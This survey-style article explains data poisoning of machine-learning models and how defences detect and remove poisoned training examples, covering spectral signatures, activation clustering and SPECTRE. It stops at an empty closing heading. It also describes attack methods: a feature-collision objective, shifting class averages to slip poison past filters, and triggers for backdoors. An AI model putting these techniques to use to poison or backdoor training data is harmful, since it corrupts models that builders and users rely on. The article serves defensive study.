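# Detecting and removing poisoned training data: how the defences work, what they cost, and why many robust methods were tested on only two classes

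## What poisoned training data is and how it can be screened

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. For a classifier, each example pairs an input (an email, a photograph) with a label ("spam", "stop sign"). Anyone who can add or alter training examples can change what the finished model does without modifying the model directly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

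The most direct defence is to find and delete the poisoned examples, then train the final model on the rest. Researchers usually call this data sanitisation or filtering, though "detection and rejection" is a plainer name.

### How poison gets in

Builders of large models seldom collect all their data themselves. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) describe a passive and an active way to poison that data. In the passive one, an attacker leaves corrupted material on the web for a crawler to pick up. In the active one, the attacker sends examples straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. Federated learning, where many people's devices train a shared model together, is more exposed because each participant controls both the data and the labels on their own device. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*,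 Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) identify outside data vendors as another source of poisoned data, and note that nobody can practically check every sample in datasets as large as deep learning needs.

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly uses the passive route. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and that these links lead crawlers to code full of logic errors. Landymore left open how many sites would join and whether AI companies could simply filter the material out.

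Few attacks on working systems have been documented, and NIST lists three. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter. And someone submitted near-copies of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal service would misclassify it. NIST attributes the short list to attackers needing some control over the training process, which is hard to get. They may not need much control, though. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which about 100 altered examples were enough to attack models trained on web-scale datasets.

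### What the attacker wants and what the attacker changes

An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy until the model is useless. In a standard example, an attacker sends the email filter SpamBayes spam filled with words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the junk folder. Routine accuracy checks can detect this damage, but Zhao and colleagues note that the victim has already paid for the training by then.

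Targeted attacks change a model's output only on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen. Goldblum and colleagues describe one against speech recognition that changes how the system transcribes a particular person saying a particular digit, but leaves it working for everyone else.

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a street-sign classifier that reads most signs correctly but reports a speed limit for any stop sign bearing the trigger, which could be as small as a sticker. Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor, because clean accuracy (accuracy on untouched test data) hardly changes and only the attacker knows which pattern to try.

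Whatever the goal, the attacker can change the labels, the inputs or both. A label-flipping attack changes only the label, as when somebody reports a batch of spam as "not spam". Cinà and colleagues mention a real case in which extremists submitted ordinary pictures of wheeled ovens to Google's image search under an antisemitic tag.

A clean-label attack leaves the label correct and changes the input. This suits situations where the attacker has no say over labelling, for instance when anyone may submit a suspicious file but antivirus software decides what to call it. It is less obvious how a correctly labelled example could do harm. One method, feature collision, relies on the fact that a model represents each input x by a list of numbers f(x), and that distances between such lists define a feature space. The attacker takes a correctly labelled base image b, picks a target image t, and searches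 for the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The left-hand term moves the poison towards the target in feature space, while the right-hand term, weighted by β, keeps it looking like b. If b shows a dog, a person checking the dataset sees a dog labelled "dog" and accepts the image. But the trained model assigns the surrounding region of feature space, including the target, to "dog".

Most backdoor attacks alter both parts of the example: the attacker stamps a trigger on an image and changes its label as well.

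### Detection and rejection, defined

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat poisoning as a game. It starts with a set C of n clean examples. The attacker, who knows C and also knows the defender's algorithm, adds a set P of εn poisoned ones. The defender receives the mixture C ∪ P without being able to tell which example came from where. A defender who screens then constructs a feasible set F, a region in the space of all possible input-label pairs, and trains only on the points inside it:

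θ̂ = argmin_θ L(θ; (C ∪ P) ∩ F)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, L the total loss (how badly the model fits the examples), and θ̂ the parameters that training returns. The defender detects poisoned examples by choosing the set F, and rejects them by intersecting the training data with F, which keeps only the examples in F.

Because F contains pairs of inputs and labels, the same photograph can lie inside it under the label "cat" and outside it under the label "dog". The defence removes clean examples that fall outside F, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from these false positives. Poisoned examples inside F stay in the training set, so an attacker who knows F will look for the most damaging points inside it. Steinhardt and colleagues define ε as the amount of poison relative to the clean data, so ε = 0.3 means that about 23% of the training set is poisoned.

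Steinhardt and colleagues also distinguish fixed filters from data-dependent ones. A fixed filter, such as a rule that admits only documents written entirely in words from an approved list, stays the same whatever the attacker submits. A data-dependent filter uses the possibly poisoned data to estimate what normal examples look like, for example by averaging each class and removing points far from the average. The attacker can then change what the filter accepts by shifting the averages. They tested both kinds on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with ε = 0.3. None of their attacks pushed test error above 4% against an idealised filter built on the true class averages, but error reached 40% when the filter used averages computed from the poisoned data.

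### Does poison have to look different?

Filtering of this kind assumes that poison must differ from clean data to have any effect. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) say nearly the same thing and conclude that defenders can treat poison as outliers, points unlike the rest. Cinà and colleagues, who include Biggio and Roli, repeat the argument. NIST is more careful and writes only that poisoned samples are "typically different".

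The argument is partly right, because an attacker who added fresh samples from the same source as the clean data would only give the defender more good data. The poisoned examples as a group must therefore shift the distribution. But each one may still look normal, and the shift may not appear in what the filter measures.

Khaddaj and colleagues built a case that falls into this gap. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Each altered picture is a more or less plausible photograph of a cat in a hat, correctly labelled, yet the trained model was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They also found a trigger in the unaltered dataset, which has no poisoned examples to reject. Adding a tennis ball to another picture can be enough to make a model answer "tennis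 ball".

From these cases, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature, so detection in general is impossible. That seems right, but every working filter makes some assumptions. They list the ones behind existing defences. Some defences assume that clean and poisoned examples separate in feature space, others that the trigger is small, and others that poison does not improve accuracy on clean data. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can usually violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, the one whose examples change the model most per example added. They reason that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

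Steinhardt and colleagues give a different kind of counterexample, in which the poisoned data stays inside the feasible set and still does damage. On IMDB film reviews, they raised test error from 12% to 23% by adding only 3% poisoned data, even against the idealised filter. They attribute this to the very large number of features in text, many of them irrelevant, which let an attacker vary the poisoned data in many ways without making it look unusual.

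The premise also fails because clean data contain outliers too. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a handful of examples. A filter that deletes rare examples will delete some of these.

Recent writers disagree about how far the premise that poisoned data looks strange still holds. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, rates most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoor attacks, although the evidence it cites on that point dates from 2021 and 2022. *TraceGuard* (2026) concedes that attackers will learn to suppress any visible difference a filter relies on, and then asks which properties they cannot suppress without substantially weakening the attack. This improves on the old premise by assuming that poison must affect the model and that some trace of the effect is hard to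 hide. Whether every attack leaves such a trace has to be tested.

### Leaving the poison in

The main alternative to searching for corrupt examples is outlier-tolerant training, which tries to learn a good model despite them. In *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence*, Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues (2020) distinguish sanitisation, which filters out contaminated samples, from robust statistics, which does not try to detect them. A defender might train many models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting, so that an attacker has to corrupt many of the models, or might use a loss function that limits how much the worst-fitting examples count.

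According to Cinà and colleagues, sanitisation requires access to the training data and occasionally a clean validation set, but does not change the learning algorithm. Outlier-tolerant methods need no clean data, but the defender must control the training procedure. In practice, the distinction between the two approaches is not always clear. One early method, RONI, excludes an example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. NIST classes it as sanitisation, while Cinà and colleagues class it as robust training.

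The remaining families of defences work on the trained model or its inputs. Model inspection tests whether the model contains a backdoor. Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the pattern that activates the backdoor. Model sanitisation repairs the model, for example by pruning it or training it further on clean data. Test-data sanitisation filters out inputs that may contain a trigger when the model is in use.

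### What a defender has to settle first

Before choosing a defence, a defender needs to know who can alter the data or the training process. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker can add examples but not change existing ones, reasoning that anyone can open a user account, whereas editing stored data requires breaking into the system. If a company hires an outside firm to train its model, the firm controls the whole training procedure, so cleaning the data beforehand doesn't protect the company if the firm is dishonest.

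*SAGE* (2026) sorts filters by what the defender already knows. Some rely on all the labels being correct, some need no prior knowledge, and some compare the suspect data with a base set of examples presumed clean. *SAGE* cites an earlier test of five defences that use a base set, in which performance collapsed even though poison made up less than 1% of that set.

The defender must also assume a poison rate, usually with little evidence. Khaddaj and colleagues give 1% of the training set as a typical figure. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% as small, and they criticise attacks that assume control of nearly all the data. A wrong guess in either direction does harm. A defender who overestimates the rate will delete good examples. A low rate doesn't make the data safe, because according to NIST, sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data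 and less well against stealthy attacks.

Each retraining is another occasion to screen the data, so a spam filter has a new one with every batch of mail, while a model trained once has only one. In all three of NIST's real-world incidents, the attackers prepared their poison after the model's release and counted on continuous updates to take it in.

Finally, the number of classes affects screening. With two classes, a flipped label can only change to the other class, and a filter can measure every example along the line between the two class averages. With a hundred classes, each example has 99 possible wrong labels, and there are 4,950 such lines, one for each pair of classes.

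A common complaint about screening is that somebody has to keep scoring new data, deleting suspect examples and retraining the model for as long as it stays in service and new data arrive. Outlier-tolerant training can handle more than two classes, as many practical systems must, despite another common complaint that it works only for binary classification, the sorting of examples into exactly two classes. Levine and Feizi tested Deep Partition Aggregation, a voting method of the kind described above, on image collections with ten and with 43 classes. The narrower question is which of the methods and guarantees developed for two classes carry over to more. This question also arises for filtering, since Steinhardt and colleagues analysed only two-class problems, though they wrote that their framework applies to more classes as well.

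## Scoring examples before any model is trained on them

A filter needs a rule for deciding which examples lie inside the feasible set F. Most rules start from a score s(x, y), which is higher the more suspicious the input x is under the label y. The defender keeps the examples that score below a threshold. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write several common filters in this form, with a separate threshold for each class so that the defender discards, for example, the most suspicious 5% of each.

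All the scores below can be computed without training a model on the suspect data. Some use raw features such as pixel values or word counts. Others first pass every example through a frozen encoder, a model already trained on other data and kept unchanged.

### Distance from the class average

The simplest score is the distance between an example and its class centroid μ_y, the average of all examples with label y. The sphere rule keeps an example if

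‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

so the accepted inputs for each class fill a ball of radius r_y.

The sphere rule gives every feature equal weight, which is a weakness when there are many features. Suppose an image has 784 features, as a small picture of a handwritten digit does, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example then lies about √784 = 28 from its centroid. Moving it 4 units towards the other class raises that distance only to √(784 + 16), or about 28.3. The distances of clean examples vary by more than this increase, so the rule would miss the shift.

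The slab rule looks only at the direction that separates the classes. For two classes, +1 and −1, Steinhardt and colleagues keep an example if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ₋y⟩| ≤ s_y

The angle brackets denote an inner product. Here the product measures how far x lies from its own centroid along the line joining the two centroids, multiplied by the distance between them. The shift of 4 units in the last example is four standard deviations along this line and would stand out. But distance in any other direction does not affect the score. If the centroids are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), a point at (0, 50) with the first class's label has a slab score of zero. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore apply both rules.

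The slab formula is written for two classes, since −y means "the other class".

Both rules need labels, but no encoder or trusted data. They catch examples far from the rest of their class, including many flipped labels when the classes are well separated. They miss poisoned examples that stay close to their class centroid. The IMDB film reviews gave the attacker many ways to do this, because the dataset has 89,527 features (one for each distinct word) and only 25,000 training examples.

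### How poison moves the average

Poisoned points can shift a centroid that the defender calculates from the suspect data. If a class has one feature, with 95 clean points centred on 0 and five poisoned points at 4, the centroid moves to 5 × 4 / 100 = 0.2. The poisoned points are 3.8 away from it, so a filter with a removal radius of 3 removes them. If the attacker puts them at 2.5 instead, the centroid is 0.125 and they are 2.375 away, so the filter keeps them.

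In the second case the poisons would have survived even with the true centroid, because 2.5 is less than 3. The poisons' pull on the centroid changes whether they pass only if they lie in a narrow band just beyond the radius. Five poisons at 3.1, for example, move the centroid to 0.155 and end up 2.945 away, so the filter keeps them. If a share p of the class is poison at position a, the poison lies (1 − p)a from the centroid and passes as long as a is at most r/(1 − p), where r is the radius. That limit is about 3.16 with 5% poison and 3.9 with 23%. The shift can also make the filter delete clean data. With the centroid at 0.2, a clean point at −2.9 is 3.1 away and is removed.

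The slab rule is more vulnerable, because poison that moves a centroid also rotates the line along which the rule measures distance. Steinhardt and colleagues found that an attacker could rotate the slab by putting nearly all the poison in one place, so that the rule accepted points far outside the original region. When the task was to tell dogs from fish, this attack raised test error from 1% to 22% with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. With five or fewer per 100, it did little damage on either of their image datasets.

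Trimming partly fixes this. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, calculate a provisional centroid, drop the 20% of the class furthest from it, and average the rest. If the clean points in the example above lie mostly near 0, trimming excludes the poisons at 3.1 from the average, the centroid returns almost to 0, and the filter then removes those poisons. Trimming doesn't help with the poisons at 2.5, which are also within the radius of the true centroid.

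### Outlier detection with trusted examples

A defender can also keep poison out of the reference by building it from checked examples. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version. The defender splits these trusted examples by class and fits an outlier detector to each class. Each detector's threshold is a high percentile of the trusted examples' scores, such as the 99th. The defender then deletes every new example that scores above the threshold for its label.

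They compared five detectors. A simple one scores an example by its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted example. The trusted reference matters because the same score is easy to defeat when the defender computes it on the suspect data. Koh and colleagues point out that poisons in a tight cluster then look normal. For example, each of six identical copies has five neighbours at distance zero.

Paudice and colleagues ran two tests, each with two classes. On Spambase, each run used 200 emails for training and another 200 as the trusted set. Poison equal to 20% of the training set raised test error from 11.2% to 19.5%. Filtering lowered it to between 11.1% and 13.7%, depending on the detector and threshold. On handwritten 1s and 7s, with 800 examples in each set, the same proportion of poison raised error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and most of the filters lowered it to between 7% and 8%. A detector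 based on local density did worst on the digits, with errors of up to 15.5%, which Paudice and colleagues attribute to density being hard to estimate when there are many features.

The method is weaker than these results suggest. The attack maximised damage without trying to avoid detection, so it pushed the poison towards the edge of the permitted range, where it is easy to detect with any distance score. Simple label flips did less damage but were harder to catch. On Spambase, filtering reduced the error they caused only from 18.0% to 14.9%. The trusted set was also as large as the training set, so a defender with 200 trusted, labelled emails could train on those alone and expect an error of about 11%. The method is useful only when the untrusted data greatly outnumber the trusted, and the experiments did not test that case. Poison in the trusted set can also corrupt the detector.

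A later comparison was much less favourable. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) ran two of these detectors on seven small datasets with 10% poison. The distance-based detector left in more than a third of the poison, equal to 3.6% of the training set. The reported figures must be shares of the whole set, because random deletion scores 9% on the same scale. On Spambase, the same detector missed nearly all the poison. Müller and colleagues required the poison to avoid extreme values, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier results.

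### Checking a label against similar examples

A flipped label leaves the input where it was, among examples of its true class. So a defender can look at the most similar examples and count how many have a different label. Dey and Islam write this nearest-neighbour disagreement as

d(i) = (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ N_k(i)} 1[y_j ≠ y_i]

where N_k(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of example i, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. If 16 of the 20 nearest neighbours of a picture labelled "deer" have other labels, the score is 0.8.

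In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used the same comparison to correct labels instead of deleting examples. Their procedure gives each example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1. They reasoned that an attacker does most damage by flipping labels far from the boundary between the classes, and that those flips are the easiest to spot.

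They tested it on tumour records, handwritten digits and emails, again with two classes each, and used only 100 training examples per run. The attack flipped labels one at a time, always choosing the flip that raised the error most. With 20% of the labels flipped, test error rose by a factor of 2.8 on the tumour data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the emails. After relabelling, the error was close to the clean level on the tumour data and emails, and slightly above it on the digits.

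The threshold in these tests was 0.5, which had no effect because, with two classes, at least half the neighbours always share the most common label. The procedure therefore gave every example its neighbours' majority label. This changes some correct labels where the classes overlap, and the method slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The defender also needs some trusted data to choose k, which is how Paudice and colleagues chose it.

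Müller and colleagues tested the neighbour check as a deletion rule, with k = 10 and a threshold of 0.6. On average, it left about 18% of the poison in place and wrongly deleted clean examples amounting to 3.1% of the training set. Results varied widely between datasets. The rule made no mistakes on one pair of clothing classes, but on Spambase it missed half the poison and wrongly deleted almost a tenth of the training set.

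The prototype margin replaces the neighbours with class centroids. It measures how much better another class's centroid explains the example than its own does:

p(i) = max_c ⟨f_i, μ_c⟩ − ⟨f_i, μ_{y_i}⟩

Here f_i is the example's list of features, scaled to length 1, and μ_c is the centroid (the scaled average) of class c. If an image labelled "deer" has a similarity of 0.3 to the deer centroid and 0.7 to the truck centroid, its margin is 0.4. An image's margin is zero if the centroid of its labelled class is the best match. This was true of about 92% of the images in the two cases where Dey and Islam counted.

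With two classes, this score measures position along the line between the centroids, as the slab rule does, but it penalises an example only for lying nearer the other class. Unlike the slab rule, it works for any number of classes. It also ranks suspicious examples more finely than a neighbour count, which can take only 21 values when k is 20.

Neither score needs trusted data, except for choosing k, and both are suited to finding wrong labels, including those that most backdoor attacks introduce. They work less well when classes resemble each other, or when many flipped examples lie close together, because those examples have matching labels and pull the centroid towards them. Dey and Islam counted the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that an attacker could relabel to match at least half of their neighbours. They found 265 dogs that could be relabelled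 as cats in this way, but no trucks that could be relabelled as deer.

### Why features from a frozen encoder help

All these scores depend on distances, and distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Distances between a trained network's features are a better guide, but if the defender trains the network on the suspect data, the suspect labels influence the features. To fit a dog labelled "cat", training moves that image towards the cats in feature space. By the end of training its neighbours may well be cats, in which case the scores would no longer flag the wrong label.

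A frozen encoder is trained without the suspect labels, so an attacker who changes those labels cannot change its features. Dey and Islam compared features from a frozen encoder with features from a model trained on the poisoned labels, using an attack that alters 3% of the labels and none of the images. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, for which guessing gives 0.5. With dogs relabelled as cats, nearest-neighbour disagreement scored 0.546 on features from the model trained on the poisoned labels. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without any labels. As a control, they trained the first model again on the correct labels, and its features gave 0.995, so the poisoned labels rather than the network had caused the low score.

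*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) similarly argues that a model trained on data with accidental labelling errors tends to memorise them, and that comparing features directly can avoid this.

The advantage is limited to scores that compare an example with its label. Some other detectors search within a class for an unusual cluster of poisoned examples. They rely on a model that has learned the trigger, which a frozen encoder has not learned. When Dey and Islam ran one such detector on DINOv2 instead of the poisoned model, its AUROC within the attacked class fell from 0.903 to 0.122.

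### When the data are unfamiliar to the encoder

A frozen encoder is useful only if it was trained on data roughly like the data being scored. DINOv2 is close to ideal for CIFAR-10, where classifying images by their neighbours in its feature space is 96.3% accurate. Dey and Islam regard this dependence on the encoder's training data as the main limit of their result, and warn that the encoder may not place similar images close together when they are medical scans, satellite pictures or industrial inspection images.

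*Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that DINOv3, a later encoder in the same series, was a strong baseline when frozen on CT scans and X-rays, which look somewhat like ordinary photographs. It did much worse on pathology slides, electron microscopy and PET scans. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found that even on chest X-rays, frozen features trailed much smaller models fine-tuned for the task by 3 to 7 percentage points. These experiments measured diagnosis and did not involve poison. But if an encoder does not separate the classes well, correctly labelled examples will often have different labels from their neighbours, and a filter that relies on such mismatches will delete many of them.

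### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label poison is harder for label checks to catch. Feature collision, for instance, targets the feature space of the model under attack. A different encoder may still place the altered dog image among the dogs, where its label looks right, and in that case the defender needs some other sign of tampering.

*SAGE* uses known poisons as the reference. In its main experiment on CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 verified examples: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A feature extractor trained on a different image collection, and then frozen, compares each suspect image i with these. The score is a weighted average

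ĝ_i = Σ_j w_ij g_j / Σ_j w_ij, with w_ij = exp(τ · sim(i, j))

where g_j is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean example, sim is the similarity of the two images' features, and τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The defender removes an image if the score is 0.5 or more.

Against three targeted clean-label attacks, this filter found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and deleted between 769 and 995 of the 50,000 images. It was less successful against clean-label backdoors, whose triggers still worked between 13% and 46% of the time after filtering, compared with about 90% or more without a defence. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisons. The clean examples have to cover all the classes, because the filter deleted several times as many clean images when they were chosen at random. Two per class would mean checking 400 examples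 on Tiny ImageNet.

The two confirmed poisons may be the hardest input to obtain. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this type. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector with that miss rate would have to check more than 1,400 random images, on average, to find two. An organisation that has traced an attack would already have them. The method also relies on the remaining poisons resembling the confirmed ones, so it offers little protection against a new attack whose poisons look different.

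*TraceGuard* needs no verified examples. It screens image-caption pairs using frozen image and text encoders. One of its six measurements extends the neighbour check to captions by finding the images most similar to a given one and averaging how similar their captions are to that image's caption. Others detect phrases whose removal makes a caption fit its neighbours better, and phrases that recur across the dataset, which the method treats as one sign of poisoning.

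Across 19 attack set-ups, *TraceGuard* removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean pairs. However, ordinary captions also repeat phrases, and some match their images poorly. The filter also deleted examples from datasets that contained no poison.

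## Scoring examples with a model trained on the suspect data

A backdoor trigger can be as small as one pixel. An encoder trained on other data may produce almost the same features with or without it, and comparing an image's label with those of its neighbours won't help if the altered image has the right label. A model trained on the poisoned set, however, learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. Several defences therefore train a first model on all the data, use it to score the examples, remove the suspicious ones, and train the final model on the rest.

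### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) observe in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that a poisoned class contains two groups of examples. In a poisoned "bird" class, for example, most of the images are birds and a few are planes with a trigger. If the network responds strongly to the trigger, the two groups have different averages in its feature space, and the gap between them increases the variance of the class in that direction.

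To find that direction, the defender takes all the examples with one label, records their features f(x) at a late layer of the trained network, and subtracts the class average f̄. The top singular vector v of these centred features is the direction in which they vary most. Each example's score is its squared position along v:

s(x) = ((f(x) − f̄) · v)²

The defender repeats this for every class, deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network from scratch. The slab rule also measures position along a line, but its line runs between the averages of two classes. Here v comes from the examples of a single class, so the calculation is the same however many classes there are.

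Some algebra shows when v points towards the poison. Let ε now be the poisoned share of one class, and Δ the difference between the average features of its poisoned and clean examples. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If this is large compared with the natural spread of the class, v turns towards Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that if neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, and

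‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then a threshold exists that less than a share ε of the clean examples score above and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones score below. With 5% poison the two averages must be about 11σ apart, and with 1% about 24σ. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the dependence on ε matters: the rarer the poison, the further out it must lie for this guarantee to hold.

The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Each attack marked images of one class with a pixel, an X or an L and relabelled them as another, the target class. The poisoned images made up 5% or 10% of the target class, or about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. Without a defence, most attacks made the network misclassify around 90% or more of the marked test images.

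At the higher rate, filtering left at most seven of the 500 poisoned images. At the lower rate, it usually left ten or fewer of 250, though in the worst case, planes labelled as birds, it left 57. Even in that case, retraining reduced attack success from 74% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The filter evidently does not have to find every poisoned image, because the few that remain may not be enough to install the backdoor.

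The same calculation failed on raw pixels. In the network's features, adding marked cars to the cat class raised the top singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether natural variety within a class would hide the poison. The filter still removed all the marked cars.

The method is still used. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code. Every attack configuration on these models reached 100% success, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

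### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the same two populations but splits each class into groups instead of looking for a direction. A poisoned network may classify both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker on it as "speed limit". It responds to the features of speed-limit signs in the first case, and to the features of stop signs together with the sticker in the second. The activations (the outputs of the network's internal units) should therefore differ.

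The defender collects the last hidden layer's activations for each example in a class and compresses them to about ten numbers, because distances become less informative in very many dimensions. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the examples into two clusters so that each example lies close to the centre of its own cluster.

Because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The clusters' relative sizes are a quick guide. In the tests, clean classes split roughly in half, and the most uneven split was 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, was less dependable because the ranges overlapped. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33, and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11.

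The most reliable check is to train another network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. Clean examples mostly receive the label they already had, while poisoned ones receive the label of the class they came from. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples that kept their label by the number that received the most common other label. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

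On handwritten digits, with 10% of every class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was the invented word "travelerthehorse" at the end of positive reviews labelled negative. It also remained accurate when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They suggest that a network must learn what separates the poison's original class from the target class, but need not learn the differences within a class.

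These tests used a lot of poison. On the traffic signs, it made up at least 15% of the attacked class, because the backdoor failed at 10% or less. When poison is rare, k-means can often reduce the distances more by splitting the clean examples into two groups than by isolating the few poisoned ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean features also separate poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

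### SPECTRE

The direction in which a class varies most may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction, perhaps because photo backgrounds differ, and 1 in a second direction. An attacker shifts 5% of the class by 5 units in the second direction. This adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 25, or about 1.2, to that direction's variance of 1, while the variance in the first direction is 100. The top singular vector therefore follows the first direction, and the poisoned examples score about the same as clean ones.

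Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, correct for this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that clean data would have a variance of 1 in every direction:

h = Σ̂^(−1/2) (f(x) − μ̂)

Here μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean features. In the example, whitening shrinks the variance in the wide direction to 1 and leaves it at about 2.2 in the narrow one, so the direction of the poison now has the larger variance.

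The estimates have to describe the clean data, but the defender has only a mixture of clean and poisoned data. Whitening with the mixture's ordinary covariance would set the variance to 1 in every direction, including that of the poison, so the poison would no longer stand out. Hayase and colleagues therefore use robust estimators, which a small share of corrupt points can shift only slightly. In one test with 125 poisoned images, whitening with the ordinary covariance found 51 and robust whitening found 124.

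The number of examples that robust estimation needs grows with the square of the number of features. The network produced 4,096 features for each image, but each class had only 5,000 images, so the defender first reduces the features to k dimensions. No fixed k worked in every test. In some cases k = 20 missed all the poison, and k = 100 found as little as 4% of it. The procedure therefore tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the highest average score after a trial removal. In the worst case, this found 87% of the poison.

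The final score is

s(h) = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened features, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. The matrix Q gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data still vary unusually. With α = 0 all directions count equally, and as α grows only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout, because weak attacks tended to defeat the α = 0 version, and strong ones the version with only the top direction.

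The comparison of the three methods used CIFAR-10, with trucks labelled as deer. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image carries one of three pixels, which spreads the poison over several directions. The attacker then uses all three pixels at once on test images. The table shows attack success after filtering and retraining.

| Pixels in the trigger | Poisoned images added to 5,000 deer | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
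|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures and clustering made the problem worse because they mostly deleted real deer images, which raised the poisoned share of the class.

The comparison puts activation clustering at a disadvantage, because Hayase and colleagues deleted a fixed number of random examples from the suspect cluster, whereas Chen and colleagues treat the whole cluster as poison. The result for spectral signatures with 250 images also conflicts with earlier work by Tran and colleagues, who removed most of the poison at the same poisoning rate on the same dataset. Tran and colleagues tried many triggers and eight pairs of classes, while Hayase and colleagues used one pair in this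 test. How well spectral signatures work seems to depend heavily on which trigger and classes the attacker picks.

SPECTRE requires the defender to estimate the poison rate, and it does not work on every dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distilled data, in which a few synthetic images replace a large training set. SPECTRE separated poison from clean data on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, its accuracy never exceeded 50%.

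### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

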